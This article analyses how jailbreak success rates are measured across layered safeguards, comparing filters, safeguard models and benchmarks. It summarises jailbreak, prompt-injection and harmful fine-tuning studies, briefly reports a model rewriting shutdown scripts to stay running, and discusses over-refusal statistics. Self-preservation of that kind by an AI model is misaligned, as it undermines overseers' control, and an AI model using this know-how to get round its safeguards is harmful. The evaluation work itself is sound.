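The vertical bar means "given that". *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards against jailbreaks, also defines an attack as successful when the safeguard allows the exchange and the generative model's response is harmful. The survey also covers screens that read the generative model's internal signals while it processes a request. Such a screen adds another factor to the product.

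### Why separate rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a tester measures each layer separately. The input screen lets through 10% of attacks, the bare model complies with 40%, and the output screen lets through 20% of harmful answers. If the layers fail independently, the system's ASR is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

The 10% of attacks that get past the first screen may be the ones that the other layers also miss, perhaps because they look like ordinary office work. The model might comply with 80% of them, and the output screen might let through 60% of the resulting answers. The ASR is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 4.8%, which is six times the 0.8% found by multiplying the rates from separate tests of each layer (10%, 40% and 20%). Those tests could give the same rates whether or not the layers tend to miss the same attacks, because they average over all attacks, including the 90% that never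 reach the model.

For two layers facing the same request, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula. If the layers fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If one layer fails on 10% of attacks and another on 20%, both fail on 2% of attacks when the correlation $\rho$ between their failures is zero, and on 8% when it is 0.5. At 0.5, adding the weaker layer to the stronger one only cuts the rate from 10% to 8%. A negative correlation would bring the rate below 2%, which developers hope to achieve by combining layers that work in different ways.

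Besides correlation, two other effects can push the real rate above or below the estimate. First, a tester who attacks each layer separately can adapt the prompt to each one, but a single prompt has to get past every layer of the assembled system. Second, layers can affect one another. For example, a standing instruction to be cautious changes the answers that the output screen checks. The only reliable way to measure the real rate is therefore to attack the whole system.

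### How many attacks pass the screen

A screen's pass rate is the share of attacks that it lets through. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, define it alongside ASR. For attack $i$ out of $n$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the screen allows it and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the judge finds the model's response harmful. Then

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i h_i.$$

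Their own subject is a service that works on encrypted requests, which its operator can't read. They built encrypted versions of three existing safeguards, whose decisions matched the ordinary versions 99.7% of the time, and tested them with 2,215 attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are the averages over six kinds of attack, with the share of 1,805 harmless requests that each safeguard blocked:

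| Safeguard | Pass rate | ASR | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.0% | 0% |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 0.06% |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 0.17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.7% | 7.1% | 1.83% |

JBShield blocked almost a quarter of the attacks, but the ASR did not fall for any of the six kinds of attack because the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. Someone who saw only the ASR of 11% might credit JBShield with stopping the other 89% of attacks, all of which would have failed against the model alone.

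Llama Guard did prevent some successes, though fewer than its pass rate suggests. It let through 33.6% of the largest group, 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks. The ASR for this group fell from 14.3% to 9.6%, but it would have fallen to 4.8% if passing the screen had nothing to do with fooling the model. Of the attacks that got past Llama Guard, 29% succeeded, twice the share among all the attacks. This is the same kind of correlated failure as in the second calculation above. All three safeguards let through at least 98.5% of the attacks spread over several messages.

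The pass rate also helps predict how changing the model would affect the ASR. Two systems could both have an ASR of 1%. In the first, the screen passes 2% of attacks and the model complies with half of those. In the second, the screen passes half of attacks and the model complies with 2% of those. If both operators switch to a model that complies with half of the attacks that reach it, the first system's ASR stays at 1% and the second's rises to 25%.

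### Seven safeguards, alone and together

Developers often recommend stacking safeguards because different methods should make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether they do by putting seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak safety training. A weak model suited the test because failures that safeguards share can be measured only if attacks succeed fairly often.

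The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and made three separate runs at each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful goals. One attack searched through combinations of ready-made framing sentences, trying a median of 720 prompts per goal. The other used a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompt, trying only 24. The last column of the table gives the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that got no answer.

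| Safeguard | ASR, search attack | ASR, rewriting attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Safeguard model screening requests and responses | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Majority vote over scrambled copies of the request | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe of the model's middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
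| Probe of an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |

Against the search attack, the safeguard model accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the attack success rate. The majority vote lowered the rate slightly, and the other five rates lie within the margin of error of the undefended rate (69% to 79%). Each defended run started from the prompts found in the undefended run and then searched further, so the rates of 75% don't show that a safeguard helped the attacker.

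The rewriting attack succeeded against the safeguard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the search attack, despite trying a thirtieth as many prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the safeguard model recognised the stock framing sentences as a jailbreak, while the rewritten requests read as harmless. They point out that 81% of the rewriting attacks still failed against it. But 78% also failed with no safeguard, so this attack gives little evidence that the safeguard model helped. The standing instruction, which was useless against the search attack, did best against the rewriting attack, so a tester who ran only one of the two would have recommended a different safeguard depending on which one they ran.

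With all seven safeguards running together, the search attack succeeded on 2% of attempts, which is indistinguishable from the 3% for the safeguard model alone. False refusals rose from 26% to 83%. Together, the safeguards refused the 60% of harmless requests that at least one of them had refused when run separately, plus another 23% that none of them had refused.

To see what the other six contributed, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the safeguard model and attacked the rest as one system. The ASR was 57%. Multiplying the six separate ASRs gives about 14%, which is too low mainly because each ASR already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts those refusals six times.

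Alotaibi and Ahmed used a better estimate, the share of goals on which the attack had beaten all six safeguards one at a time. At 47%, it was still ten points too low, and the estimates for four pairs of safeguards were 7 to 9 points too low. They attribute the gaps to interactions between the layers, but luck probably explains much of them, because the search is partly random. The results of two runs against the undefended model had a correlation of only 0.62. Each run succeeds on 74% of goals, but by the formula for two layers, both would succeed on only about 67%. The estimates for the three pairs of nearly useless safeguards were similar, at 65% to 67%. The estimate counts only goals on which the attack succeeds every time, so it would be too low even with no safeguards.

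No two safeguards failed on the same goals noticeably more often than two runs against the undefended model succeeded on the same goals. Some goals were easier than others, and accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation between the failures of the six weaker safeguards. Correlated failures therefore don't prove that two safeguards share a technical weakness. Whatever causes the correlation, multiplying the safeguards' separate rates gives too low a rate for the whole system.

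The researchers repeated the tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses far more readily. Even with no safeguard, the search attack succeeded on only 15% of attempts. The probe of the middle layer blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but, like JBShield, hardly changed which ones succeeded. Both models are small and old, and every attack used a single message, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The difference between the two attacks is more likely to apply to them, since newer safeguard models also have to recognise harmful requests that look harmless.

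### When the judge refuses to grade

Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge was a language model with its own safety training, and it refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge from another developer graded all 240 and counted 167 as successful attacks.

If a tester's program records a judge's refusal as a failed attack, the ASR is too low. In the search attack, this error would have been 7 to 9 points for the undefended model and for every safeguard except the safeguard model, which blocked nearly everything before the judge saw it. The undefended rate would have dropped from 74% to 66% while the safeguard model's stayed at 3%, making the undefended model look safer and the safeguard model look less useful.

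A judge is most likely to refuse to give a verdict when a response is very harmful, so the missing verdicts are not a random sample. Testers can report these cases separately and pass the responses to a second judge, as this study did. The study's remaining verdicts may still have been too lenient. One of the researchers read 618 responses, mostly ones that were difficult for the judge, and counted 494 successes, compared with 402 in the automated labels. The researcher's labels would have raised the ASRs by up to 6 points.

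### Safeguard models on unfamiliar prompts

A safeguard model's pass rate depends on which attacks the tester tries, and developers may have trained the model on the public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safeguard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as research or corporate work. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

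These figures need some care because they combine accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were ordinary, harmless conversations, but only ten of the new ones were harmless. A screen that passes nearly everything would therefore score well on much of the public set and badly on the new one, even if it was equally poor at recognising harm in both. Young's totals make it possible to calculate accuracy on the harmful prompts separately. The ranges in the last two columns allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

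| Safeguard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop reflects a real decline in performance, but Llama Guard's 26-point drop comes from the mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Granite Guardian, which Young singles out as generalising best, caught about half of the harmful prompts in both.

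Qwen3Guard's drop may have occurred because it was trained on the public prompts, or because it learned a style of attack that the new prompts don't share. Young acknowledges that the test can't distinguish between these causes. Some labels are also debatable. In one of the new prompts, a person claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a vendor database. An honest employee might ask the same thing, so a screen that lets the question through hasn't clearly failed.

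Whatever the cause, the effect on a system's ASR could be large. Suppose an input screen passes 10% of familiar attacks and two thirds of unfamiliar ones, roughly Qwen3Guard's figures. If the other two layers still let through 40% and 20% of the attacks that reach them, the system's ASR is 0.8% for familiar attacks and 5.3% for unfamiliar ones.

Young also found that two safeguard models sometimes answered the harmful prompt instead of giving a verdict. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Users normally don't see a safeguard model's output, so the answer would usually stay hidden. But the operator's software still has to allow or block the request without a verdict. Allowing it raises the ASR, while blocking it may increase false refusals.

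### Missed harm and false refusals

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 safeguard models on two error rates. The false negative rate, or missed harm, is the share of unsafe content that the safeguard model labels safe. The false positive rate is the share of safe content that it labels unsafe. These false positives lead to false refusals if the system blocks whatever the safeguard model flags. The test content was 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, along with the reasoning and final answers that four small models produced in response.

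Few of the 18 safeguard models were good at both catching harmful content and letting safe content through. Llama Guard 2 and Google's two ShieldGemma models flagged too much safe content, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and several others missed too much harmful content. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.6% of the unsafe ones and flagging 9.1% of the safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on final answers, missing 10.6% of the unsafe ones and flagging 14.8% of the safe ones. Both did much worse on requests disguised by encoding. The labels came mostly from a majority vote of three language models, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

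ShieldGemma's error rates depend heavily on the test. Wu and colleagues found that it flagged far too much, but in Young's study ShieldGemma-9B flagged too little, catching only 32% of harmful prompts while letting through 96% of harmless ones. The two studies used different prompts, and the instructions given to the safeguard model also matter. Young found that changing the instruction template moved the smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy between 49% and 69%. An operator therefore can't expect a safeguard model's published error rates to hold in another system.

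Adding a second screen usually reduces missed harm at the cost of more false refusals, because a harmless request also has to get past every layer. If the screens' false positive rates are $f_1$ and $f_2$ and their errors are independent, the share of harmless requests blocked is

$$1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2).$$

Using PolyGuard-8B to check requests and YuFeng-XGuard-8B to check answers would reduce missed harm to about 1%, but the system would block 23% of harmless requests. If the two models tended to make errors on the same cases, the system would miss more harm and block fewer harmless requests than these figures suggest.

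### Why attack success rate alone rewards refusal

Alotaibi and Ahmed accidentally built a system that refused everything. With all seven safeguards around Llama-2-7B-chat, none of the 300 attacks succeeded, which is a perfect result by ASR alone. But the system also refused all 100 harmless requests on similar topics and all 400 in a second test. Without any safeguards, Llama-2 had already refused half of the first 100.

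Even a low false positive rate can affect many people when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its screen catches 90 of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The screen then blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, and fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is harmful. At PolyGuard-8B's false positive rate of 9.1%, it would block about 91,000 harmless requests.

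The share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks depends on who uses the service. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the probe of Vicuna's middle layer to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests on sensitive topics. The people wrongly refused are therefore mainly those whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Scale Labs makes this complaint about cybersecurity, where most safety benchmarks count every refusal as a success, even when the user wanted help defending their own systems.

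One remedy is to combine the two sides in a single score. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of requests that could serve either attackers or defenders, uses "refusal quality":

$$\text{refusal quality} = \text{correct compliance rate} + \text{correct refusal rate} - 1.$$

A system that refuses everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that answers everything. If every failed attack is counted as a correct refusal, Vicuna-7B under the search attack scores 0.71 with the safeguard model alone, 0.18 with no safeguards, and 0.15 with the full stack of seven. The full stack has the lowest ASR but scores slightly worse than no safeguards.

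The score gives both errors the same weight, which is rarely what an operator wants. One successful request for help with a biological weapon could do more damage than thousands of false refusals, but a false refusal may do more harm than a mild insult. Publishing the two rates separately lets readers choose their own weights.

### How FORTRESS reports both sides

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a test set from the company Scale AI, gives each model two scores. It contains 500 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same subject. For example, one harmful prompt asks for a famous 1950 robbery to be replayed with modern technology, including how the robbers disable the security systems. Its harmless partner asks for an account of the original robbery.

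For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains particular harmful content. Three language models answer each question, and the response's risk score is the percentage of questions that get a majority "yes". The average over all harmful prompts, from 0 to 100, is a graded score, not an ASR. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses.

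These are some of the results that Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard listed in September 2025:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 61.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

The leaderboard ranks models by risk score alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 shared first place because their margins of error overlapped, although Claude refused almost three times as many harmless prompts. Lower risk doesn't always require many more refusals, since Claude 4 Opus had less than half the risk score of Gemini 2.5 Pro and refused about as few harmless prompts.

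Small differences in over-refusal scores mean little. A rerun of the political violence section in Inspect Evals, a UK government library of AI tests, gave GPT-4.1 mini an over-refusal score of 2.3, three times the original 0.76. The section has only 132 prompts, so the difference amounts to two prompts.

The leaderboard's treatment of filters is a more serious problem. Some providers block certain prompts before the model can respond. According to Scale AI, a blocked harmful prompt gets a risk score of 0, but a blocked harmless prompt doesn't count as a refusal. A provider could therefore lower its risk score by adding a crude filter, without raising its over-refusal score. A provider that blocked all 1,000 prompts would get a perfect 0 on both.

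A test of the bare model can reasonably leave blocked harmless prompts out of the refusal count, but it should then leave out blocked harmful prompts too. For a test of the whole system, Alotaibi and Ahmed's rule is fairer. It counts a false refusal whenever a harmless request gets no answer, whichever layer stopped it. On the current leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra has a risk score of 13.4, Gemini 4 Neon 14.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.6, with margins of error of 1.4 to 1.9 points. These gaps are small enough that a few dozen blocked prompts could change the order.

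## Comparing systems with safeguards and systems without them

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of base prompts against bare model A and 40% against bare model B. B's developer sells access to it behind a filter that stops 90% of otherwise successful attacks. A's developer publishes the weights and leaves filtering to whoever runs them. The table also shows what would happen if A ran behind B's filter.

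| Comparison | A | B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 20% | 4% | B |
| Both bare | 20% | 40% | A |
| Both behind B's filter | 2% | 4% | A |

The rates for the systems as released describe what an attacker can get today by downloading A or opening an account with B. The rates for the bare models show which model resists the attack better by itself, and they predict what would happen if B's filter failed or somebody stole B's weights. The rates for both models behind the same filter matter to a company building a chat service that will put its own filter in front of whichever model it picks. B is the worse choice for that company, although B looks five times as safe as A when the systems are compared as released.

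Even a mediocre filter would put B first, because B's rate falls below 20% once the filter stops more than half of the successful attacks. B's lead as released therefore doesn't show that its filter is good. The 2% for A is only an assumption. Filters and models often miss the same attacks, so a tester would have to run A behind the filter to measure its actual rate.

People can also meet A in more than one form. If a share $q$ of harmful requests goes to hosting companies that run A behind the filter, and the rest goes to unfiltered copies, the rate over all requests is

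$$0.20 - 0.18q.$$

The average equals B's 4% when 89% of requests go through filtered hosts. It is useful for measuring casual misuse, since casual users take whatever service is at hand. A determined attacker will look for an unfiltered copy, so the 20% rate applies to all of their attempts.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis had to choose between these comparisons for its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. The index combines five tests, four of which come from public evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. FORTRESS is Scale AI's set of paired harmful and harmless prompts. The original OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts for finding models that refuse safe requests, according to *RefusalBench*, a study of refusals in biology (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). Artificial Analysis developed the fifth test, AA-Safety-Adversarial,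 to check whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to interpret, because few people would dispute that a model should refuse the harmful requests.

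Each model's score is a mean of its refusal rate on harmful requests and its compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. A filter can therefore raise or lower the score. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is a weighted arithmetic mean with two thirds of the weight on refusals, and that a filter blocks nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed but lowers compliance with harmless requests by 5 percentage points. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests without the filter would gain about 10 points from it, while one that already refuses 98% would lose about half a point. The attack success rate would fall in both cases, so ranking by that metric alone would favor the filtered version of each model.

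Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. It says this simulates how a motivated actor could engage with each model. In the example, the index compares A and B as released. Artificial Analysis also offers a separate ranking of open-weight models, all tested without classifiers, which comes much closer to comparing how well developers trained them.

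### The case for leaving the filter out

Someone who downloads A can run it without a filter, so testing A behind one would add an obstacle that this attacker doesn't face. An attacker can't remove the filter from B, because the developer runs both the model and the filter. On this argument, it is fair to test A without a filter and B with one, because attackers face the same difference.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so it survives the download. But it may not survive the attacker. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and compliance with dangerous biology requests rose sharply. They measured each model's "effective dangerous capability" before and after:

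$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}.$$

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the model answers correctly. The score is accuracy multiplied by the share of dangerous requests the model complies with, so a model with 70% accuracy and 10% compliance scores 0.07. If fine-tuning raised compliance to 95% and left accuracy unchanged, the score would be 0.67. Across models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the gap between scores before and after fine-tuning grew with size, mainly because larger models were more accurate. Multiple-choice accuracy is a rough guide to how much practical help a model can give, so the score is more useful for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is.

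The result complicates Artificial Analysis' choice to remove the filters but keep the refusal training, because a motivated actor could remove both. A test without either would probably give most open-weight models a very high ASR, with too little difference between them for a useful ranking. The index's open-weight scores therefore apply to an attacker who can download and run a model but won't modify it.

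Closed models can sometimes be modified too, because some providers let customers fine-tune them through an API. *Illusory Safety* (2025), also from FAR.AI, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro were vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, as was an open-weight version of DeepSeek R1. Those models are old, but where a provider still offers fine-tuning, a test through the ordinary service may understate what a motivated customer could get the model to do.

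### DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined how much protection DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, has without outside filters. They sent it requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but under three kinds of attack, success rates were 98% to 100% in every domain.

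The attacks took little work. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It took about 15 minutes and succeeded every time without changes. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes to prepare, and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues describe this as a test of the model's built-in safeguards, but they ran it through DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have placed a filter. This makes almost no difference to the attack results, because a filter can only block answers that the bare model would have given. A 98% ASR through the API therefore implies an ASR of at least 98% for the bare model on the same prompts, apart from random variation between runs.

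The refusals are harder to attribute, because the model may have refused all of the direct requests itself, or a filter may have blocked some of them. A low ASR measured through a company's API is therefore weak evidence that the model itself would refuse without the company's filters.

The result doesn't seem limited to DeepSeek. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), FAR.AI tested an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under attack.

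Struppek and colleagues add that developers can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a shared jailbreak may keep working on those copies indefinitely. A company that hosts the model can still put a new filter in front of its own copy, which protects the public from casual misuse of the hosted service but not from misuse of downloaded copies.

### What a mixed ranking gets wrong

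One objection to testing open weights without filters is that the ranking then compares a finished product with a component. Few businesses would offer a model to the public without a filter, so a business that rejected A because it ranked below B could end up with the model that is weaker behind its own filter. However, the index is about motivated attackers, and A is easier for them to misuse. Artificial Analysis also says that it wants to help users and decision-makers choose models, and a business making that choice needs attack success rates measured with the filter it plans to use.

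Readers of the ranking can also mistake a filter's effect for the effect of a model's training. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) traced what stopped each attack on a team of AI agents. The researchers hid malicious instructions in tool results and stored notes, and counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker phrase appeared in the final answer. The table covers 90 attacks on each of four models, before the researchers added their own defence.

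| Model | Stopped by provider's filter | Handled safely by model | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run locally | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B, run locally | 0 | 84 | 6 |

Hossain and colleagues measured an attack success rate of zero for GPT-5, Claude and Llama, but Azure's filter stopped 60% of the attacks on GPT-5. They did not test GPT-5 without the filter, so if a developer moved it to a provider without that filter, its rate could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

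As with JBShield, a count of blocked attacks can overstate what a filter adds. When the researchers put their own filter in front of Llama, it blocked all 90 attacks, but Llama had already handled them safely without the filter. When they added the same filter to the GPT-5 system, the number of blocked attacks credited to Azure fell from 54 to 22 because the new filter caught many attacks first.

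Even so, a breakdown of refusals gives useful limits. For the same attacks, and ignoring random variation,

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{system}} \le \text{ASR}_{\text{bare}} \le \text{ASR}_{\text{system}} + \text{share blocked by filters}.$$

If B's service had an ASR of 4% and its filter blocked half of all attacks, the bare model's ASR would be somewhere between 4% and 54%. If the filter blocked only 1% of attacks, the bare model's ASR would be at most 5%, and readers could safely credit most of the protection to the model. Artificial Analysis' launch article distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. Publishing this split for every closed model would largely answer the objection.

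Outsiders who see only a system's responses have to infer which refusals come from the model and which from its safeguards. Weidener and colleagues sent identical biology research prompts to 19 models and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, although the 95% interval ran from 6 to 78 after the researchers allowed for the small number of models. Almost all of the refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) were labeled as safety policy refusals. Changing the system prompt moved the refusal rates of Anthropic's models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models tested.

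Weidener and colleagues conclude that the refusals came from how they accessed the models, such as through a filter in Anthropic's service, more than from the weights. The evidence fits this explanation, but training can also teach a model to refuse a whole subject in standard words. Sending the same prompts to one Claude model through two services with different filters would test this better.

The study *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which examined how much of the refusing a guardrail does itself, avoided this uncertainty in some of its experiments by running three open-weight models on the researchers' own machines, where no hidden vendor filter could affect the results. For five models reached through APIs, it counted every empty response as a refusal. That rule is sensible for measuring a system's ASR, but it counts a filter's blocks together with the model's own refusals.

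### Open models behind a host's safeguards

An open-weight model's score without safeguards can greatly overstate its risk if most people use it through a service that has them. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested a later version of DeepSeek's model with and without added guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no say over the tests or conclusions.

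Attacks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. They also reduced a behaviour unrelated to malicious users, rewriting shutdown scripts to stay running, from 40% of the relevant cases to 12%. That result is harder to interpret because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated.

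Concordia AI concludes that the safety of DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on how someone deploys it. A ranking with a single entry for the model would leave out one of its two sets of results. The results without guardrails apply to someone who downloads the weights, and those with guardrails apply to a customer of a service with similar protections.

Artificial Analysis could reasonably reply that hosted versions of the same model differ. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of six open-weight models with copies the company ran itself. On tests of tool use, scientific reasoning and long documents, 24 of the hosted versions scored significantly lower. Hosts compress the weights, limit the length of answers and sometimes introduce bugs. The index measured only accuracy, but safety could vary at least as much because hosts also choose their own filters. A local run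 without filters at least gives a reference that other testers can reproduce.

This is a good reason to publish the bare result, but not to publish it alone. A tester could also choose two or three popular hosts and list each by name as a separate system, with the date of the test. Those listings would apply only to those hosts.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades each system against a reference group of open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference models run without filters, a commercial service could earn a good grade mainly because it has a filter. MLCommons describes a good grade as evidence that a system poses no more risk than the reference models within the tested scope, not that the system is risk-free.

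The comparison is even more lopsided for image and video generators. Many of them can't refuse a prompt as a chatbot can, and will produce some output for any prompt. A hosted service can screen both the prompt and the output, while someone running an open generator can switch off both checks. Unless the developer removed certain content from the training data, nearly all of the difference between the two success rates will come from the filters. Comparing such generators without filters mostly measures what they are able to depict.

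### Ranking only one kind of system

Testers can avoid the dispute by ranking only similar systems against each other. FAR.AI's leaderboard of jailbreak costs, for example, started with four proprietary models. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, instead tested open-weight models for its first safety leaderboard for AI agents, published on 3 December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 models. The agents worked in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether they had helped.

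On average, the agents carried out the request in about 15% of runs. The rate was lowest for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, at 3.6%, and highest for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, at 44.2%. The any-of-5 rate was 28.8% on average and 68.3% for the MiniMax model.

All 15 models in the table have open weights, so none was tested with a filter that the others lacked. The ranking still depends on the attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 8.4%, less than a month after FAR.AI had reported success rates of up to 99.4% against it. In Arena's test, no person pressed the agent after a refusal, so the test measures how readily agents carry out requests much as real users wrote them.

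Arena plans to test closed models by the same method. It can keep the requests, the sandbox and the judge the same, but it can't switch off a filter inside another company's service. Once open and closed models are in one table, Arena will face the same problem as Artificial Analysis.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

A more general solution is to publish several results for each model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (FAR.AI, 2025) argues for this. Its "pre-mitigation" test measures what a model can do before any safety intervention, including refusal training. Its "post-mitigation" test measures whether the protected system refuses dangerous requests, even under attack. The first shows how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and the second shows how likely that is. A bare model such as A falls between the two, since it has refusal training but no filter.

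At the time, few developers published results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported the capabilities of versions of Claude with fewer refusals, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. FAR.AI found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek R1. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which graded AI companies on safety, also gave OpenAI credit for testing models before applying safeguards.

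FAR.AI compared four models, all now long out of date, to show how the two results could be used together. It tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
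| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

FAR.AI treated a score above 60% on knowledge or above 20% on compliance as a warning sign. GPT-4o exceeded both limits and was the most worrying. The other three models had similar compliance rates, but o1 scored higher on knowledge, so a leak of its weights or a successful jailbreak would matter more. ASR alone would not have shown this difference.

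The case study is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as a measurement of the models. FAR.AI describes its thresholds as arbitrary, and a knowledge threshold of 50% would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same group as o1. The researchers also had no access to the models as they were before mitigation, so they measured knowledge by asking the released models questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. The resulting scores could be too low if safety training had suppressed some of what the models knew.

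A tester can sometimes use one set of attacks to evaluate both a bare model and a filter. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) measured how often jailbreaks succeeded against bare open-weight models and how often filters such as Llama Guard detected them in prompts or responses. Reusing the attacks takes little extra work and keeps everything except the filter constant. But attacks developed without the filter aren't adapted to evade it, so the result may understate what a persistent attacker could do against the full system.

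When a developer changes both the training and the filter, how much each appears to contribute depends on which is tested first. Suppose that extra training halves B's attack success rate without the filter from 40% to 20%, and that the filter stops nine in ten otherwise successful attacks, with or without the extra training. If the filter is added first, it lowers the rate by 36 points and the training lowers it by another 2. If the training comes first, it lowers the rate by 20 points and the filter lowers it by another 18, so the final rate is 2% in both cases. Testing all four combinations shows that the training halves the rate and the filter divides it by ten, regardless of the order.

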